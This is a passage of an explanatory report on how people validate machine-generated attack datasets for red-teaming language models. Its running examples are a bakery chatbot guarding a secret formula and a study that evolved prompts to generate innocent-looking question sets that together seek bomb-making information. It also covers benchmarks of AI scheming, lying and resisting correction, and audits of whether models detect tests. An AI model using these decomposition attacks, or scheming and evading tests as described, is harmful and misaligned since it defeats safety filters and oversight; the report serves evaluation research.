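# Human validation of machine-generated attack datasets: what raters judge, why they disagree, and how many are needed

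## What it means to validate a machine-generated attack dataset

A machine-generated attack dataset is a collection of prompts, question sequences, conversations or staged scenarios that a language model or another algorithm wrote to make an AI system misbehave. Some entries are blunt requests for forbidden help. Some are jailbreaks, which wrap such a request in wording meant to get past the system's safety training. Others are series of questions that look innocent individually but are dangerous in combination. Validating the dataset means checking, usually by asking people, that the entries are what their maker says they are and that they are similar enough to what real users write for test results to be meaningful.

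Developers use these datasets to test models and to train defences. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. In the automated version, one model writes the attacks and another, the target, responds to them. The tester then counts how often the attacks succeed. Developers also use the same attacks, alongside examples of ordinary traffic, to train a detector, usually a small program that reads incoming messages and flags suspicious ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places automated red teaming on the boundary between test data and training data, because prompts that expose a failure can go straight into the training meant to repair it. A bad entry can therefore distort both the test results and the training.

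Researchers use machines to write attacks mostly for practical reasons. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google system for generating test queries, notes that writing them by hand is slow and hard to scale, and that the results may reflect the writers' limited outlook. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) studies image generators and uses both people and a machine. People write the first prompts, and the machine expands them using strategies drawn from 3,748 human-written attacks. This increased geographic and demographic coverage about twentyfold on average.

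The best count of machine-generated datasets comes from *SafetyPrompts*, a review presented in 2025 by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues. It covers 144 open text datasets for language model safety published between June 2018 and December 2024, nine of them from 2020 or earlier and 59 from 2024 alone. Of the 102 released since the start of 2023, 21 (about a fifth) consist entirely of machine-written prompts or questions, most often written by a variant of GPT-3.5. This share excludes the many recent datasets in which a model expands a human-written core. Hand-writing was the most common method over the whole period (70 of the 144), and the researchers usually did the writing themselves. Datasets published since the review's cutoff, such as *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), for which a model writes ten prompts per harm label in two languages, show that machine generation continues, but a few examples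 can't establish its present share.

The review also found that researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets for evaluation only, and that 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 186 use data that stays fixed after release. A faulty entry can therefore persist for years as other teams copy it into new datasets and test new models on it.

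### How an item can fail

Suppose a bakery chain runs a customer-service chatbot and has told it to keep the gingerbread formula secret. To test the chatbot, the chain asks a language model (the generator) for 100 attacks. Each attack is a set of five questions that a rival might ask. Each question is harmless on its own, but the answers together would reveal the formula. The generator's only rule is that it must never use the word "recipe". An *item* is one thing that people rate, which here is a whole set of five questions.

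Some items will have lost their intended meaning. An item has *validity* if people who read it still find the meaning or label its maker claims for it. (Measurement specialists also use the word for whole tests, asking whether a score reflects what it is meant to measure.) Suppose 20 of the 100 sets drifted into general chat about Christmas baking. The chatbot answers all 20, as it should, and wrongly answers 10 of the 80 real attacks. If the tester counts every full answer as a breach, the breach rate is 30%, although the rate on real attacks is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. If the tester counts only answers that leak the formula, the reported rate is 10%, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. A detector trained on all 100 sets also learns to flag harmless questions about baking.

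A high failure rate is therefore not enough by itself to validate a generated set. Rashid and colleagues' queries produced failure rates up to five times those of human-written ones, but that figure is usable only because human reviewers also checked whether the queries were on topic. The reviewers found that every medical query was, while 2% of the self-harm queries concerned mental health in general.

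An item can also keep its meaning but lack *naturalness*, the quality of reading as if a person wrote it. If every gingerbread attack opens with "As a passionate home baker, I would love to understand", a detector can score almost perfectly on fresh attacks from the same generator just by recognising that opening, but it will miss the real rival, who types in fragments. Repetition is one warning sign that researchers can measure. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked their own benchmark in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* and found that ten prompt skeletons accounted for 21.8% of all items and 26.4% of those they had built or adapted.

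Generated attacks can also break the rules set for them. If the prohibited word "recipe" appears in 15 of the 100 sets, and the chatbot catches all 15 but only 40 of the other 85, the reported catch rate is 55%. For disguised attacks, the only kind the bakery wanted to test, it is 47%. Generators do make this mistake. In *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, Suresh Kumar and Cummings (2026) generated 60 five-question sets to train a detector, and 13 of them contained a word that the instructions had prohibited. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes more ordinary faults that persist in large pipelines even as models improve, such as broken formatting and text that stops halfway.

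Finally, an item may pass on all these counts and still be something nobody would send. *Realism* means that the item could plausibly occur in real use. For example, the writer of a fluent, human-sounding message might announce that he works for a competitor and wants to steal the gingerbread formula. The bakery's chatbot refuses and its refusal rate goes up, but this shows only how it handles a request that no real thief would send. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, are crowded with self-incriminating phrases that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely use. Real attacks to compare them with are scarce, since Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets of natural exchanges between users and models.

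*Deceptiveness* needs separate treatment because a high rating does not necessarily indicate a good attack. The rating records how strongly a rater believes that an item's author is hiding a harmful purpose, so an attack that fools every rater will get a low rating. An item that has lost its harmful purpose can also get a low rating, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the rating alone.

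### From generation to acceptance

Validation begins with recording each item's intended label when the item is generated, so that there is a label to check. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used GPT-5 to write candidate queries with misleading wording, each from a specification that named the correct label and the kind of misleading cue.

The next step is filtering. In the same study, a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled every candidate without seeing the intended answer, and further checks looked for unnatural or ambiguous wording, unsupported premises and too much overlap with the examples given to the generator. The 220 queries that passed became the final set. The researchers froze it before running any tests, because dropping items after seeing which ones a system got wrong can produce almost any score. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, a model instead grades each prompt as high quality,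 acceptable or poor and rewrites the poor ones, which can introduce new faults.

Automatic filters can check a whole dataset, but human review costs more, so people often see only a sample, ideally one spread across the dataset's categories. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, generated 320 harmless counterparts to the harmful requests in HarmBench and sampled 100 of them for human review. Three *raters* (people who judge items, also called annotators, coders or participants) judged each item without seeing one another's answers. They answered three questions: whether complying would cause real harm, whether the request looks harmful on its surface, and whether a user would plausibly send it. Asking these separately is good practice because a request can look alarming but be harmless. For 97 of the 100 items, no rater saw real harm, and all 100 passed as plausible requests.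 However, the raters were three of the paper's own authors, who presumably knew that the items were meant to be harmless, so the same result from outsiders would carry more weight.

The outcome of the rating step is a table with *N* rows, one for each item, and *K* ratings in each row. The *Membrane* study has N = 100 and K = 3, and with three questions that makes three such tables and 900 ratings. Here is a tiny one for the bakery, with N = 4, K = 3 and invented deceptiveness ratings from 1 (surely innocent) to 7 (surely hiding something):

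| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1: syrup, spices, oven heat | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Set 2: allergies and ingredients | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Set 3: storage and suppliers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Set 4: a real customer asking about opening hours | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

Set 4 is a control item, mixed in to show how the raters score something that is not an attack. Sets 2 and 3 have the same mean, even though all three raters gave Set 3 middling scores and split completely over Set 2.

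The meaning of a split like that depends on the question. If two raters disagree about whether the word "recipe" appears, one of them misread, and a text search will settle the matter faster than either rater. If they disagree about whether an item seems deceptive, both may have judged reasonably. Rater A may have been thinking of a parent with an allergic child and Rater B of a competitor. There is no answer key for this question. The bakery knows what it told the generator to write, but a generated item has no human author whose intentions somebody could look up. Many questions fall between these two kinds, such as whether an item falls under a written policy on medical advice.

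The two kinds of question also interact. On the seven-point scale that Suresh Kumar and Cummings used, the 13 sets with a prohibited word averaged 5.22 for deceptiveness, against 4.23 for the 47 that obeyed the rule. Including the 13 would have raised the overall mean to about 4.4, making the generator look better at deception because it had broken the rule. Whether an item should be included also depends on how it will be used. Suresh Kumar and Cummings excluded the 13 sets from their analysis of the human ratings but included them when training the detector, reasoning that it should also catch people who name the forbidden thing outright.

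Once the table is full, researchers measure how far the raters agree, usually with a coefficient that allows for agreement by chance. They then combine each row into a single label or score and decide what to accept or reject. Chen and colleagues followed this whole sequence for their benchmark, which contains six datasets written with the help of the model DeepSeek-R1 and then reviewed by hand. They sampled items by task, source and difficulty, and had three people with a background in language technology label each one. They used the majority label, and an arbiter settled disputed cases. In the sample, 96.3% of items fitted their intended task, 93.7% of labels matched the human consensus and 4.8% of items remained ambiguous. The agreement coefficient was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the items labelled as attacks, 88.9% met the intended criterion for a successful attack.

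These figures are respectable, but they mean that a set of 1,000 such items would have about 63 wrong labels, enough to hide a small difference between two models. A team that rates only a sample can estimate the share of bad items and accept or reject the whole dataset. It can remove individual bad items only from the ones it has rated, because it doesn't know which of the others are bad.

### What practitioners report doing

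Few teams seem to work this systematically. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets, and ten reused existing ones. Eight reported some form of human evaluation. Most had no particular criterion for choosing raters. One hired them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and others recruited students or collaborators. The interviewers found no common standard for selecting raters or designing the evaluation.

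These practitioners mostly used "evaluation" to mean judging the target model's *responses* to see whether an attack had worked, so the figure of eight in 22 doesn't show how many checked whether the attacks themselves were valid items. They seem to have considered validity case by case, often when something looked wrong. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation. Another noticed that many of the harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a popular question-and-answer set, were rewordings of one another. A third could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked.

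Scale partly explains this. One interviewee had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, and another said human evaluators are very hard to recruit even for the final step. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so company practice may well differ.

Yu and colleagues found that 198 of their 210 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Developers who try to address it mostly use votes among raters and measures of agreement. Both methods are based on the idea that disagreement should be reduced, which not all developers accept. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed only five people who build safety benchmarks and found them divided. One said reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, and wanted the field to put more work into it. Another, who works in mental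 health, had done that work through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of expert annotation, in a field where he found that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to identify harm. A third saw disagreement as a fact about safety itself, because stereotypes that matter in one part of the world may not matter in another. This developer thought a good benchmark should cover the whole range of views instead of pressing raters towards one correct answer.

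## What raters are asked to judge

A rater judges each of the bakery's sets on four separate qualities, and the judgments can differ widely for the same set. For validity, the rater judges whether the answers together would give away the gingerbread formula; for naturalness, whether a person wrote the set; for realism, whether anybody would really send it; and for deceptiveness, whether the writer is hiding something.

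A set of questions about syrup temperatures, written in the style of a corporate brochure, may extract the formula and still sound machine-written. Rewriting it with a real customer's abbreviations and spelling mistakes makes it sound human. If the customer asks for the boiling point of syrup at five different altitudes, the set still sounds human, but it's hard to imagine who would send it. A rival's blunt question about what is in the gingerbread is natural and realistic, but raters will give it a low deceptiveness score because the rival hides nothing.

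Researchers use these words loosely, and a scale labelled "realism" may measure something else, so the exact question matters more than the label. In an extreme case from *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether language models recognise evaluations, GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of professional tasks. Its score for "this is a test" was between 0.00 and 0.05 when the question was about the motivation behind a transcript, but above 0.89 on the same transcripts when the question was about their origin. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can consist of genuine work problems. Human raters may be less sensitive to wording than GPT-5.4, but a team that rewords its question halfway through a study should still expect the scores to change.

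### What each answer format records

The format of the answer also limits what a team can learn. Here are the common ones, applied to the bakery:

| Format | Example question | What the answer records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of label | Is this an attack or an ordinary enquiry? | The rater's category, which the team can check against the intended one | How close the call was |
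| Yes or no | Would a customer send this? | Whether the rater's belief passed that rater's own threshold | How far above or below the threshold it was |
| Likert scale | How plausible is this, from 1 to 5? | A position on an ordered scale | Whether two raters mean the same thing by a 4 |
| Human or computer | Who wrote this? | A guess about origin, which is right or wrong | Whether the item works as an attack |
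| Ranking | Put these six sets in order of realism. | The order within the group | Whether even the best set is realistic |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of these two did a real customer send? | How often the generated set passes for the real one | Whether both look odd, or both look fine |

Yes-or-no answers are quick to give and easy to count, but they depend on both how a rater judges the item and how sure that rater must be to say yes. Two raters may both think it 60% likely that a customer would send a set. If one says yes to anything above 50% and the other only above 80%, they will appear to disagree. Adding a "not sure" option helps the raters, but the team must then decide how to count those answers. With five yeses, three noes and two "not sures", the result is 50% yes if the team counts the unsure answers as noes, 62.5% if it ignores them, and 70% if it counts them as yeses.

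A Likert scale records how strongly a rater agrees with a statement. Averaging the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which usually nobody has checked. The ratings are also hard to interpret if the statement is vague. If a rater "strongly disagrees" that a text follows realistically from a summary, the text may contradict the summary or just tell an unlikely story.

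Ranking and pairwise comparison avoid the problem of personal thresholds, because strict and lenient raters both have to put something first. Ranking is also efficient, since ordering six sets gives the order of 15 pairs. But ranking only shows how the sets compare with each other, so it can't reveal that all six are terrible. Pairwise comparison with a genuine item avoids this problem, because the genuine item gives a fixed standard that doesn't depend on how good the other generated items are.

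### Genuine items as a baseline

With the other formats, the team has to add that fixed point itself. If the bakery's generated sets average 3.7 out of 5 for realism, the team can't tell whether that is good until the same raters have scored questions from real customers. If the real questions average 4.6, the generated sets are still less realistic than real ones. If they average 3.6, these raters find the generated sets about as realistic as real questions. The real questions should be mixed in without labels and should resemble the generated ones in length and topic. Otherwise, raters may only be reacting to a difference such as length.

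Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, included such a baseline when they tested nine word-level attacks. A word-level attack is an algorithm that swaps words in an existing text until a classifier's output changes, ideally without a human reader noticing. Earlier work provided little evidence about what readers noticed. Of the 15 earlier attack papers the study listed, 11 used six participants or fewer, including three that used none.

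The researchers ran the attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and 378 adults judged more than 3,000 texts. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five attacked reviews shuffled with five untouched ones, and never two versions of the same review. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, said whether it followed grammar rules, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and chose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered".

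Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the untouched reviews, so the attacks lowered accuracy by about 17 points. The other 11 points of error on attacked texts are ordinary disagreement over what counts as a positive review. Participants also flagged 60.3% of the attacked texts as computer-altered, along with 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Together, these rates mean that they were right about 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The attacks clearly failed this test, though less badly than if participants had flagged no genuine texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an attack should aim for the 21% rate of genuine texts, since even those don't reach 0%.

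Some attacks did well on validity but badly on naturalness, or the reverse. Readers correctly labelled 86.8% of the texts from one algorithm, Kuleshov, which is about as good as for the originals, but they flagged 63.9% of them as altered. Another algorithm, BAE, had the second-lowest share of flagged texts (50.6%), but readers correctly labelled only 55.4% of its texts, barely better than guessing. A team that asked raters only one of the two questions could therefore have chosen an attack that did badly on the other.

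Clarity, however, correlated with naturalness. Readers flagged 86.8% of the attacked texts they had given the lowest clarity score and 25.5% of those they had given the highest. The latter rate is close to that for untouched reviews.

The grammar results are stranger, and they may come from misreading the answers to a yes-or-no question. The paper reports that participants were *less* suspicious of texts in which they had noticed grammar errors (44.6% flagged) than of texts in which they had noticed none (73.0%), and it concludes that grammar doesn't explain naturalness. However, the questionnaire first asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?" and later, with the original alongside, whether the attack introduced errors, so a yes meant good grammar in the first question and bad grammar in the second. If the analysis reversed the first set of answers, participants were actually more suspicious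 of texts with errors, as one would expect.

Two other results support this suspicion. CLARE has the highest score of the nine attacks for errors present and the lowest for errors introduced, while BERTAttack has the reverse. Participants also appeared to report fewer errors as the number of altered words rose, whereas an automatic grammar checker found more. The suspicion is unconfirmed, but checking the published answers could settle it. It doesn't affect the figures for labels or for flagged texts.

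### When a model writes the whole attack

A word-level attack alters a human-written text, so a simple test of its validity is whether readers still give it the label they would have given the original. When a language model writes an attack from scratch, there is no original to compare it with, so raters have to check it against the instructions given to the generator or a description of what the item should do.

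The "human or computer" question has also changed. Raters could recognize many of the attacks from 2023 by their clumsy synonyms, but current models write fluent sentences. Their mistakes are more often in the situation, such as a customer with no reason to ask or an assistant with access that no real company would give it. Real users also now let models draft their messages, so text that sounds machine-written isn't necessarily unrealistic. Items have grown from 50 words to whole conversations and simulated workplaces, in which one part can be convincing and another absurd.

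A study of lie detection falls between the old situation and the new one, because a model rewrote entire texts but the originals still existed. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) used true and invented personal stories and a classifier trained to tell them apart. People and the model Llama 3.3 rewrote the stories to flip the classifier's label, with instructions to keep the meaning.

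To check whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning, 349 other people rated ten texts each. They read a three-sentence summary of the story, followed by the original, a human rewrite or a machine rewrite, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the text "follows realistically from the summary". Each text got about three ratings. Despite the word "realistically", this was a validity check, because a rewrite that fits the summary as well as the original does has presumably kept its meaning.

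The machine rewrites scored about as well as the untouched originals, averaging 3.66 against 3.56, a difference that was not statistically significant. Human rewrites averaged 3.15, clearly lower.

However, a simple classifier using 30 linguistic features separated the machine rewrites from the originals without error on a test set of 114 texts, but was only 70% accurate with human rewrites. So raters can judge that a rewrite keeps the original meaning even when a program can reliably recognise its style. A detector could use that style as a shortcut, as it could with the bakery's "passionate home baker" opening.

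### What happens when a team drops low-rated items

Pfründer and colleagues then used the scores to filter the human rewrites. They removed rewrites one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the Bayes factor for a difference between human rewrites and originals fell below 10. The Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference, and by that point the evidence for a difference was fairly weak. The filter removed 70 of the 293 human rewrites, or 23.89%. The machine rewrites as a group already matched the originals, so the researchers kept all 278.

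This rule makes the two groups' average scores similar, but it doesn't catch every bad item. If the scores within each group roughly follow a bell curve, the published means and spreads put the cutoff at about 2.7. On the same assumption, about 17 machine rewrites also scored below 2.7 but were kept because their group scored well overall. Nearly 50 of the 570 originals would also have scored below 2.7. An original can't have lost its own meaning, so those low scores must have some other cause, such as a thin summary or three harsh raters. The paper's main comparison, of how well people and the model fooled the classifier, is therefore between the better-rated three-quarters of the human rewrites and an unfiltered set of machine rewrites.

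With three ratings per item, the result also depends heavily on which raters happen to score it. Suppose 10% of all possible raters would give a decent rewrite a 5, 40% a 4, 30% a 3 and 20% a 2, for an average of 3.4. If three of them score it, there is still a 14.6% chance that their mean will be 2.67 or lower and the rewrite will be discarded. With nine raters, the chance is about 1%.

Suppose 300 rewrites are all exactly this good. If a team drops every rewrite with a mean rating of 2.67 or lower, it will lose about 44 of them, and the average of the rest will rise from 3.40 to 3.55. That would nearly match the originals in the study, although no rewrite has improved. The team has only removed the rewrites that happened to get low ratings, and new raters would give the remaining ones an average of 3.40 again.

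Rewrites do differ in quality, so some of the 70 surely deserved to be removed. The study also took its scores from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between stories, rather than from raw means. Such models usually pull extreme scores towards the average, which should reduce the problem. But a team that filters on a few ratings per item should collect new ratings of the items it keeps, rather than quote the same ratings as proof that the filtered set is good.

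### Rating whole scenarios

Benchmarks for AI agents and assistants now often consist of staged situations, for which "realism" is a broad term. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) contains 904 scenarios, many of them machine-generated, that put models under pressure to lie, manipulate or resist correction. A model grades the responses, and its grades were first compared with those of human graders in a separate test. To check the scenarios themselves, 100 people rated 100 of them, with five raters per scenario. The overall realism score was 4.10 out of 5.

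That figure is the average of five dimensions. Raters scored clarity (whether the user's intent is clear) at 4.35, relevance (how important it is for AI to handle the situation well) at 4.23, and scenario fit (whether the scenario tests the behaviour it claims to test) at 4.17. Naturalness and plausibility, the two dimensions closest to realism, scored lowest, at 3.91 and 3.86. A scenario can be clear, important and a good test of the intended behaviour but still unlikely to happen, so the average of these two, about 3.9, is a fairer summary of realism.

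Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility score to the deliberate attacks among the scenarios, such as jailbreak attempts, which don't represent typical use. This explanation is reasonable, but the study describes no genuine conversations among the rated items, so there is no way to know whether 3.86 is low. The same raters might give real jailbreak attempts 3.5 or 4.5. Human reviewers had already filtered the machine-generated scenarios for realism, so the score describes the filtered benchmark, not the generators' raw output. Petrova and Burden both work for Prolific, which supplied the raters. The company sells access to human raters and has an interest in showing that such studies work. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but a repeat by an outside team would be welcome.

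*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which an AI agent does an ordinary job with software tools and has an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal. Human raters judged the realism of 40 scenarios using a rubric of 12 questions about the organisation and the agent's role, immediate task, long-term goal and tools. They answered each question on a scale from 1 to 4, based on what an expert would say. A 1 means that the situation makes no sense, a 3 that it could reasonably happen, and a 4 that the expert has seen practically the same thing before. The raters could consult outside references to check whether a tool or workflow was plausible.

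Descriptions like these give raters a common reference point, which the bare question "how realistic is this?" does not. They don't fully replace genuine items, because logs from real companies might not score 4 either. The paper also doesn't report how many raters it used, which matters because raters often agree poorly on realism.

Asking separate questions keeps individual weaknesses visible. The published results cover 11 of the 12 questions, omitting the one on whether individual tool calls are plausible, and average about 3.3. The scenarios scored well on whether the role exists in real organisations (3.88) and whether the organisation itself could exist (3.83). They scored worse on whether someone in that role would have so much access and autonomy (2.88), and worst on whether the agent could solve its task with the tools provided (2.70).

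That lowest score matters more than the average. The benchmark requires that an honest agent can finish the task, so that any scheming isn't simply a response to an impossible job. If some tasks are unsolvable, the benchmark has a validity problem, even though the rubric lists solvability under realism. The model Qwen3-32B had scored 200 scenarios on the same questions, with an average of 3.21. It gave its highest marks to the immediate task, the one of the rubric's five parts that includes solvability. The paper calls the human and machine ratings consistent, which is fair for the averages but not for solvability.

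### The realism win rate

Scores on a scale are hard to interpret without genuine items for comparison, so some researchers have made that comparison part of the measure. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how easily transcripts of audits made with Petri could pass for real use. In Petri, one model tests another by inventing a situation, playing the user and faking the tool results.

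A language model judge compares one audit transcript with many different real transcripts, one at a time, and picks the more realistic transcript in each pair. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit. An audit picked over 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20%.

Ordinary Petri audits of coding agents had an average win rate of 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the model running the audit could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. When the judge correctly spotted an audit, common clues were a workplace that looked too clean, unnatural user behaviour and artificial pressure. All three became rarer with the real materials.

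Kissane and colleagues also had the same model rate each transcript by itself, from 0 for certainly a test to 10 for certainly real. The ratings bunched around a few values, and the model sometimes rated real coding sessions as near-certain tests. Win rates varied more smoothly, which makes small improvements easier to see. They also tried a third format, in which the judge looks for one audit hidden among many real transcripts, but dropped it because the judge seemed to pick the odd one out for irrelevant reasons, such as length.

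A win rate still depends heavily on the real transcripts in the comparison. When the researchers compared real transcripts with one another, conversations containing harmful requests regularly lost to everyday coding sessions. An audit about a harmful request may therefore lose because of its subject. The result also depends on whether the comparison covers a single message or a whole transcript. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a tool for writing user prompts made an audit's opening message more realistic, but not the transcript as a whole.

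A realistic audit can win less than 50% of the time. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, first measured how often real coding sessions win against a separate set of 30 real sessions, and got 43%. Audits that picked up a real session partway through and continued it won 42%, while audits written from scratch won 29%. The audits written from scratch therefore have a gap of 14 points to close, not the 21 that a 50% target would imply. The near-tie between the continued audits and the real sessions is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because much of each continued transcript is the real session and the invented part lasts for at most three exchanges.

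The choice of judge matters too. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each tested model judged its own audits. Standard audits won 10% of comparisons when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the tested model and the judge, and 2% when Claude Opus 4.8 was both. Repeatedly revising each step of the audit with feedback from the tested model raised these figures to 26% and 7%. The figures for Opus may be lower because it is better at spotting audits, rather than because its audits were less realistic.

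All these win rates come from model judges, which are the right choice for these researchers' main question, whether a model can detect that it is being tested. But as Ahlqvist and colleagues note, the win rate is probably closer to an upper bound on a model's awareness, because the judge is told that one transcript is a test and has a real one to compare it with, while a model being audited has neither advantage.

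A model's verdict is much weaker evidence on the bakery's question of whether an item resembles what people really send. People may miss clues that a model uses, as the raters of rewritten stories may have missed a style that a simple classifier could detect every time. People may also notice things that a model misses, such as a customer who is far too patient. A win rate of 32.8% from a model could therefore correspond to 15% or 50% from people. Showing people the same pairs would answer the question. This would be cheap for short items like the bakery's, but slow and expensive for coding transcripts that run to dozens of turns, whose raters would also need to know what a normal coding session looks like.

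## One validation study from start to finish

The study by Suresh Kumar and Cummings, published in May 2026, describes the whole process from generation to human rating in enough detail for a reader to check most of its conclusions. It concerns a person who wants to learn how to build a bomb and, instead of asking directly, sends an AI model five questions that each sound like ordinary curiosity. The researchers needed examples of such question sets to train an embedding-based detector, and they wanted people to check the examples first.

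Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the sets. An evolutionary procedure improved the instructions given to it. A program started with eight simple versions of the instructions, had a language model reword them, generated question sets from each version, scored the results and carried the best forward, for ten rounds. The main score was a ratio:

deception score = similarity of the whole set to the topic ÷ average similarity of its single questions to the topic

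The program measured similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. If one of the bakery's sets as a whole had a similarity of 0.6 to "gingerbread formula", and its questions averaged 0.4 separately, the set would score 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Very vague questions could also produce a high ratio by lowering the average, so a second score rewarded instructions whose sets had an overall similarity above 0.5.

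No human judgment entered these scores. The human study was the test of whether the program had been improving something that people could perceive.

### What the participants did

The researchers took the best instructions from the start (the baseline), after five rounds and after ten, which the paper calls generations 0, 1 and 2. They used these to generate 19, 22 and 19 sets of questions, respectively, and wrote ten harmless sets by hand as controls, for a total of 70 sets and 350 questions.

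The researchers recruited 52 adults aged 18 to 65 through posters and through academic and social networks. None had specialised technical knowledge. The researchers chose non-specialists because the moderators who would see these questions in practice can't be experts in every dangerous subject. Participants worked online without supervision and received a $30 gift card if they answered at least 228 of the 240 questions.

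In phase 1, each participant saw 100 single questions drawn at random from the 350. For each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the author was "trying to deceptively obtain dangerous information". In phase 2, they saw all 70 sets of five questions. They rated the author's intent again, this time considering the five questions together, and judged whether the answers would provide enough information for a dangerous act.

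Phase 1 produced at most 52 × 100 = 5,200 ratings, an average of about 15 for each of the 350 questions. Because the draw was random, some questions will have had only eight or nine ratings and others more than 20. In phase 2, each set could receive up to 52 ratings on each of the two questions raters answered about it. The set averages are therefore much steadier than the averages for single questions, although a set's five questions together received about 74 ratings in phase 1.

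The random draw also means that hardly anyone rated all five questions in a set before rating the whole set. On average, a participant had seen 1.4 of the five in phase 1, and in about 18% of cases had seen none. Comparing the phases therefore mostly shows differences in group averages, not whether individuals changed their minds.

### Harmless alone, suspicious together

A good item in this study should get a low rating for each question and a high rating for the set, so the difference between the ratings is more informative than either rating alone. If a single question looks dangerous, a filter that reads one message at a time can catch it, and the item is no use for training a detector that reads whole conversations. If the whole set looks innocent too, it may be well disguised or harmless.

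| Instructions | Sets generated | Removed for a forbidden word | Sets analysed | Average gap between phases | Printed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| After five rounds | 22 | 11 | 11 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After ten rounds | 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

To compare the phases, Suresh Kumar and Cummings used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. They found a significant difference at every stage. Because they ran six tests, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which lowered it to about 0.0083. The highest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference) was 0.006.

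The gaps are small for a scale that runs from 1 to 7. The 47 sets that the researchers analysed averaged 4.23 in phase 2. Weighting the three gaps by the number of sets gives an overall gap of about 0.58, so the single questions must have averaged about 3.65. The researchers wanted the single questions to look relatively benign, but 3.65 is only slightly below the middle of the scale. The overall gap is also much smaller than that of an ideal item, which might move from 2 to 6.

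The combination of questions also may not have caused the whole rise. Everyone did phase 1 first, and six out of every seven questions in it came from the generated sets, so by phase 2 the participants had a fair idea of what the study was about and may have become more suspicious of everything. If ratings of the ten harmless sets also rose by 0.4, this general suspicion would account for nearly all of the rise. The paper plots the ratings of these controls but doesn't give their gap as a number. It reports six tests and calls all six results significant. Five of them cover the three stages and the two comparisons across stages, so the sixth was presumably the controls. If so, the ratings of harmless sets shifted too, and a reader needs to know by how much and in which direction.

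Participants also saw the 13 sets with a forbidden word, which the researchers excluded only when they analysed the ratings. If each of those sets used the word in just one question, a participant who drew 100 of the 350 questions in phase 1 would have read about four questions with the word, and about 99% of participants would have read at least one. A question about household chemicals would then look somewhat more suspicious, and excluding the 13 sets from the analysis can't undo that effect on the remaining ratings. A team could avoid this problem by checking for forbidden words before showing anything to raters.

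### Two questions with nearly the same answer

The two phase 2 questions are about different things, yet their answers had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers therefore reported results only for the question about the author's intention.

That is a reasonable way to shorten the results, but the correlation doesn't show that individual participants treated the questions as the same. If it compares set averages, as the paper's method suggests, it can hide differences between a person's answers to the two questions. Suppose two people rate two sets. On the first set, one person answers 1 and 3 to the two questions and the other answers 3 and 1. On the second set, they answer 5 and 7, and 7 and 5. Both questions average 2 for the first set and 6 for the second, so the averages match perfectly even though neither person ever gave the same answer to both questions.

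A simpler reason for caution is that people without technical training can say whether five questions seem suspicious, but can hardly know whether the answers would be enough to build a bomb. The raters probably relied on their general impression. Similarly, if the bakery asked passers-by whether a set would reveal its gingerbread formula, most would judge how nosy the questions sounded, and it would take a baker to answer properly. The study had no such expert check, so it tested only whether the sets looked dangerous.

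### What filtering did to the stages

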